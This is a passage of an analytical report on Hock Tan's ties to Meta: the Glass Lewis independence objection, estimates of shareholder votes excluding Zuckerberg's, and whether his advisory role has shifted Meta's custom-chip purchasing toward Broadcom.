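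- Shareholders therefore could not regard Tan as "unquestionably independent", and Glass Lewis classified him as an affiliate of Meta.
- An audit committee should consist only of independent directors, and Tan was on Meta's.

Glass Lewis objected to Tan's seat on the audit committee, not to his being a director. It said it would not have opposed him over the Broadcom relationship alone, so Meta could have answered the objection by taking him off the committee. Instead, Meta merged its audit and privacy committees the following month and kept him on the combined one. By Glass Lewis's count, 80% of the audit committee had been independent in May 2025, which suggests that it had five members and only Tan was not independent, while on the new committee he was one of three.

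Tan qualified as independent under the Nasdaq and SEC tests that Meta's board applied, so the recommendation did not mean that Meta had broken any rule. Glass Lewis made its own judgment and counted twelve of the fifteen directors as independent, while Meta counted fourteen. The two they disagreed about were Tan and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in several companies that Meta later bought.

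Glass Lewis was also wary of the work Robert Kimmitt's law firm did for Meta, but it accepted him as independent because Meta had explained how the firm kept him away from that work and its fees. A similar explanation for Tan might have changed Glass Lewis's mind, but Meta gave none.

The specialists were silent in 2026 because proxy advisers mostly write about the people and proposals on the ballot. Tan had taken himself off it, and shareholders do not vote on a company's advisers. His departure also removed the one thing Glass Lewis had objected to.

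### The 2025 vote on Tan

On 28 May 2025, shareholders cast 4.74 billion votes for Tan and withheld 255 million, according to the results Meta filed with the SEC. That gave him 94.9% support, but most of the votes for him were Zuckerberg's, so the figure overstates his support among other shareholders.

Meta does not publish results by class of share, so outsiders have to estimate how everyone else voted:

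1. The shares represented at the meeting carried 5.198 billion votes, which Meta put at 92.61% of the total. The total was therefore about 5.613 billion.
2. Glass Lewis put Zuckerberg's share at 61.0%, or about 3.424 billion votes.
3. Taking these away from the votes for Tan leaves about 1.314 billion.
4. The 255 million withheld votes were then about 16.3% of all the votes cast by other shareholders.

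The estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares for Tan. He must have voted nearly all of them for Tan, because the other shareholders cast only about 1.57 billion votes. *Meta AGM Results*, a post by the governance newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov, uses the same method for the 2026 meeting, with an exact count of Zuckerberg's votes: 3,418,879,127. That is within 0.2% of the estimate for 2025.

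The table applies the calculation to the other directors.

| Director | Withheld, all votes | Withheld, without Zuckerberg's votes (estimate) | Glass Lewis's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peggy Alford | 14.0% | 44.6% | Withhold |
| Marc Andreessen | 13.9% | 44.2% | Withhold |
| John Elkann | 10.6% | 33.6% | For |
| Andrew Houston | 9.8% | 31.1% | Withhold |
| Tony Xu | 9.8% | 31.1% | Withhold |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 7.3% | 23.4% | For |
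| Hock Tan | 5.1% | 16.3% | Withhold |
| Tracey Travis | 3.6% | 11.4% | Withhold |
| Robert Kimmitt | 2.1% | 6.7% | For |
| Nancy Killefer | 1.0% | 3.2% | For |
| John Arnold | 0.9% | 2.8% | For |
| The other four | 0.4% or less | 1.3% or less | For |

Tan drew the seventh-most opposition of Meta's directors, well below several colleagues who had no large supply contract with the company. Glass Lewis opposed Alford, Andreessen, Houston and Xu partly or wholly because the board had ignored a shareholder proposal to give every share one vote. Investors seem to have objected much more to unequal voting rights than to Tan's ties to Broadcom.

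Arnold is a better comparison for Tan because he joined the board on the same day and has no known business with Meta on the scale of Broadcom's. Other shareholders withheld less than 3% of their votes from him. The gap of more than 13 percentage points between the two men probably has a lot to do with Broadcom and the audit committee, but the cause can't be determined more precisely because shareholders don't give reasons when they withhold votes. Investors also did not simply follow Glass Lewis, since they opposed Elkann, whom it supported, about three times as heavily as Travis, whom it did not support.

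The vote could not have removed Tan. Meta elects directors by plurality, so the nominees with the most votes fill the seats. With fifteen nominees for fifteen seats, each needed only one vote to be elected.

Tan first stood for election to Meta's board in 2024. Glass Lewis gives 81.6% as the lowest support for any Meta director that year, counting Zuckerberg's votes, so Tan received at least that. His support could have been much higher, so the figure doesn't show whether opposition to him grew as Meta's payments to Broadcom doubled.

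Shareholders have repeatedly asked Meta to publish the results by class of share, which would make these estimates unnecessary. PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta* records 17.13% support for a proposal that would have applied from the 2025 meeting. A proposal on the same subject won 20.6% in 2025, or about 66% excluding Zuckerberg's votes.

### The May 2026 meeting

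Tan's move came up only briefly at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) records that Tan and Travis had retired from the board and that the company acknowledged their service. It lists no discussion of Broadcom or of the advisory role, though a summary may leave out a shareholder's question.

Shareholders who disliked the Broadcom dealings could still have withheld votes from Killefer, the only member of the audit and privacy committee who was staying on. Mr. CorpGov calculated that, excluding Zuckerberg's votes, her support fell from about 97% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. But she had become the committee's chair in the meantime, and the committee is responsible for Meta's privacy record as well as its deals with insiders, so the fall may have had nothing to do with Tan.

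Elkann's result suggests that a protest over Broadcom would have achieved little. He kept his seat even though, according to Mr. CorpGov, he had only 44.6% support without Zuckerberg's votes. Mr. CorpGov also points to his attendance, which was below 75% of meetings in 2025.

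## Has Meta come to depend more on Broadcom since Tan became its adviser?

Meta is on course to buy far more from Broadcom than it did in 2025, but nothing published by early December 2026 shows that Tan's advice is a reason. Most of the expected growth comes from the agreement the companies announced in April, six weeks before he left Meta's board. In October, Meta expanded its use of chips and other hardware from Nvidia and AMD, including networking equipment that competes directly with Broadcom's.

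### What would count as evidence

The worry is that a seller's advice could tilt Meta's purchases towards his own products. Higher payments to Broadcom would not confirm this by themselves, because Meta is buying more of almost everything. Better evidence would come from:

- Broadcom's share of Meta's chip spending. A rising share would fit the worry, though it could also mean that the MTIA chips work well.
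- Design work that changes hands. Meta could give an MTIA chip to one of Broadcom's competitors, or give Broadcom work that a competitor does now.
- Work that Meta takes over itself. A tilt here would probably look like nothing happening, with Meta's engineers growing more capable while Broadcom kept the same part of the job.

Meta does not publish its chip spending by supplier, so outsiders have to estimate the share from what the suppliers say.

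### What Broadcom told its investors

On 3 June, a week after leaving Meta's board, Tan told investors that Broadcom expected to deploy three gigawatts for Meta through the end of 2028 under the new agreement, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. He said Broadcom had received the first order, for one gigawatt of MTIA chips and networking, and would start delivering it in the second half of 2027.

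The three gigawatts are probably part of the same plan announced in April as "more than one gigawatt", rather than an increase on it. Tan said they came under the April agreement, and he had already talked about multiple gigawatts in March. Only the first gigawatt was an order, and the other two were a forecast.

On Broadcom's next call, on 2 September, Tan said the Meta partnership "remains on track" and that Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA chips by the end of 2027, according to Statementdog's English and Chinese transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The table compares his forecasts for the three customers whose orders he measured in gigawatts.

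| Customer | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Multiple gigawatts" in 2027 and beyond | 3 GW through 2028 | 3 GW through 2028 |
| Anthropic | 1 GW in 2026, over 3 GW in 2027 | Over 1 GW in 2026, another 5 GW from 2027 | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027, 10 GW more in 2028 |
| OpenAI | Over 1 GW in 2027 | 1.3 GW in 2027, as part of 10 GW by 2029 | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |

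Between June and September, Tan added ten gigawatts for Anthropic and none for Meta. If his advice had quickly won Broadcom extra orders from Meta, they might have appeared in these figures. But three months is a short time, and Tan said demand for 2027 already exceeded the supply Broadcom had secured.

Broadcom has not said what it earns per gigawatt from Meta. On the September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon compared Broadcom's revenue forecasts with the total of about 30 gigawatts Tan had outlined for 2027 and 2028, and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Meta's first gigawatt would cost about five times the $2.3 billion it paid Broadcom in 2025, and all three gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion.

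The true figure could be higher. Tan cautioned that customers might not have all 30 gigawatts running in time, and the same revenue from fewer gigawatts would mean more revenue per gigawatt. In June another analyst had recalled Tan speaking of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. The amount also varies between customers, so any estimate for Meta is rough.

Meta matters less to Broadcom than these sums suggest. Its three gigawatts are about a tenth of Rasgon's total, and Tan expected Anthropic to be the largest buyer of Broadcom's custom chips in 2027 and 2028, with OpenAI second in 2028. Meta could therefore spend much more with Broadcom yet have less bargaining power over it. That would give Meta a reason to stay close to Tan even if it had little use for his advice.

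### The chip due in September

On 9 July, Reuters reported on an internal Meta memo in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026). According to the memo, Meta planned to start manufacturing the MTIA chip code-named Iris in September, after six weeks of testing had found no major problems. Iris is probably the MTIA 400, because the MTIA 300 was already in production by March and, according to *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026), the MTIA 450 and 500 are code-named Arke and Astrid.

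It is not clear whether Iris has reached Meta's data centres, since the memo described only a plan. In September, Tan said Broadcom expected "production shipments" of an MTIA chip for inference and recommendation during the quarter that ended around the start of November (Wheatley, 2026, *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*). He did not name the chip, but the date fits Iris. That quarter's results, expected in mid-December, should show whether the shipments went ahead, but not whether Meta had started using the chips.

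Deliveries under the one-gigawatt order do not start until the second half of 2027, so any chips shipped in autumn 2026 presumably belong to an earlier order. In that case, Meta probably decided to buy them while Tan was still a director.

There is no sign that Meta has taken over any of Broadcom's design work. Reuters reported that Broadcom was helping to design Iris, and Duprey describes the two chips due in 2027 as co-developed with Broadcom. But Meta had announced all three chips by March, so Broadcom's part in them is weak evidence of what Tan has advised since May.

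Meta also works with other chip companies. In July, Liu's *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (2026) cited industry sources who expected Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners and also named Arm and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. This suggests that Meta has alternatives to Broadcom, but it is not evidence that a competitor has taken over an MTIA chip.

### The October deals with Nvidia and AMD

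On 26 October, Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, mainly to pay for AI infrastructure. It would start with a $35 billion offering and could later sell another $60 billion on the market. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) reported that the three companies had expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion between them. The next day, Deutscher's *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (2026) reported that Nvidia would buy $3 billion and AMD $1 billion, which leaves about $1 billion for Broadcom.

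The hardware plans announced with the share purchases are more relevant to Tan's role. Meta will use Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and Vera processors more widely. It will also buy more of Nvidia's Spectrum-X Ethernet equipment, including switches, which direct traffic between servers. Broadcom sells competing Ethernet switches, and networking made up almost 40% of its AI revenue in the quarter it reported in June. Meta's decision to buy more of this equipment from Nvidia suggests that Tan is not successfully steering it towards Broadcom.

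Meta has adopted Helios, an AMD rack that combines 72 of AMD's GPUs with its other processors. On 28 October, Dina (2026), in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta*, quoted AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that Helios was "now running at Meta". Meta had agreed to take six gigawatts' worth of AMD chips before Tan became its adviser, so its adoption of Helios also partly fulfils an older contract. Those six gigawatts are twice what Broadcom expects to supply through 2028.

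Duprey reports that Bank of America expects Meta to save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips. The bank assumes that Meta spends about $200 billion on new capacity, that chips make up 60% of this, and that custom chips are about 40% cheaper than the alternatives. These figures give a rough idea of how Meta's chip spending might divide between the two.

Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the $8.5 billion, but it gives $48 billion, which is what Meta would save if it replaced every chip it would otherwise buy. The bank must therefore have assumed that Meta would replace only some of them. Working backwards:

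1. A saving of $8.5 billion at a 40% discount means custom chips would replace about $21 billion worth of other companies' chips.
2. That is about 18% of the $120 billion chip budget.
3. Meta would pay about $13 billion for the custom chips, or roughly 11% of what it would then spend on chips.

On these figures, nearly nine-tenths of Meta's chip spending would still go to other companies' chips. This is a calculation from an outside estimate. Some of the $13 billion may go to suppliers other than Broadcom, but that amount is close to what Rasgon's figure implies for one gigawatt.

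Broadcom's share of Meta's spending will probably still rise. According to the July memo, Meta planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing in 2026 and double that in 2027, while the first gigawatt under the April agreement could multiply Meta's yearly payments to Broadcom several times. But the share would rise from a low base, and mainly because of an order Meta committed to in April.

The share purchases do create a new tie between Meta and Broadcom. Devon Coombs, who teaches finance at Santa Clara University, told MarketWatch that investors need to know how much of the chipmakers' revenue reflects independent demand and how much their own investments support. In Meta's case that support is small so far, since the $5 billion is less than 4% of the $135 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to invest in 2026. Broadcom's holding would also be far below the 5% at which Meta's rules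 on deals with insiders would again cover its contracts. If owning shares brought influence over Meta's purchases, Nvidia would gain more than Broadcom.

### How Google's choice of suppliers compares

Google is a useful comparison because it also develops its chips with Broadcom but has not made Tan a director or adviser. On the June call, an analyst asked Tan about concerns that Broadcom was losing some of Google's business. Tan replied that Broadcom would like to win every TPU design, but he expected "some diversity of sources". The investment bank Macquarie took this as an admission that Broadcom was losing part of the work, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026).

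MediaTek is the main competitor for that work. In September, Tan told investors that Broadcom was already shipping its latest TPU, version 8i, ahead of MediaTek's version 8t, although MediaTek had started earlier. He was arguing that Broadcom is faster, but he also confirmed that Google now has two companies working on TPUs.

Google has therefore spread its design work, while Broadcom remains the only design partner Meta has named for MTIA. This difference has ordinary explanations, though it is also what one would expect if Tan's position were protecting Broadcom at Meta. By Tan's account, Google has been working on custom chips for ten years and Meta for three. Google also plans to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs from Broadcom each year, enough that it can afford to develop two designs at once. And chips take so long to develop that Google must have hired MediaTek well before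 Tan became Meta's adviser.

Meta's GPU purchases protect it if MTIA fails or arrives late. They help it less in negotiations with Broadcom over the next MTIA chip, where a second design partner would be more useful.

### Traces of Tan's advice

Tan discussed Meta only as a customer in his prepared remarks to investors in June and September, and did not mention advising it. Meta's leaders did not credit him either in the remarks on custom chips that Duprey quotes. Susan Li, the finance chief, said on Meta's second-quarter call that the chips would provide "long term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage". Zuckerberg counted "our own chips" among the things Meta had built for itself.

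Li's "leverage" makes sense against Nvidia and AMD, since Meta can threaten to buy fewer of their GPUs, but not against Broadcom, which would gain if Meta bought fewer.

Tan's remarks to investors may be the closest thing to a public sample of his advice to Meta. In September he said that a chip developed for a customer's own AI models would "outperform any GPU" at half the cost. He may well tell Meta the same, but eight weeks after those remarks Meta expanded its GPU plans with Nvidia and AMD. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have expanded them further without his advice.

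### Why the contract hides the effect of the advice

Meta signed the April agreement before Tan became an adviser. If he had cut all personal ties with Meta in May, Broadcom would presumably still deliver the same chips on the same dates. Even large sales to Meta in 2027 will therefore be little evidence of his influence.

Chips take so long to develop that it is harder to tell whether Tan's advice has changed what Meta buys. Anything he said about the roadmap in the summer of 2026 would mostly affect chips due in 2028 or later. Comparing purchases before and after May would not isolate the effect of his new role either, because he was already a Meta director and the head of a main supplier. Demand has also grown everywhere. Broadcom's AI revenue more than tripled in a year, and most of it came from customers that Tan does not advise.

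Decisions that the April agreement leaves open would be a better test. Meta may order more than the planned three gigawatts, and it will eventually have to choose who helps design the chips that follow the MTIA 500. If it chose Broadcom again without seriously considering MediaTek or another competitor, the worry would become more plausible, though Meta might simply be satisfied with Broadcom's work. Telling the difference would require knowing what Tan recommended and what Meta's engineers wanted before they heard from him.
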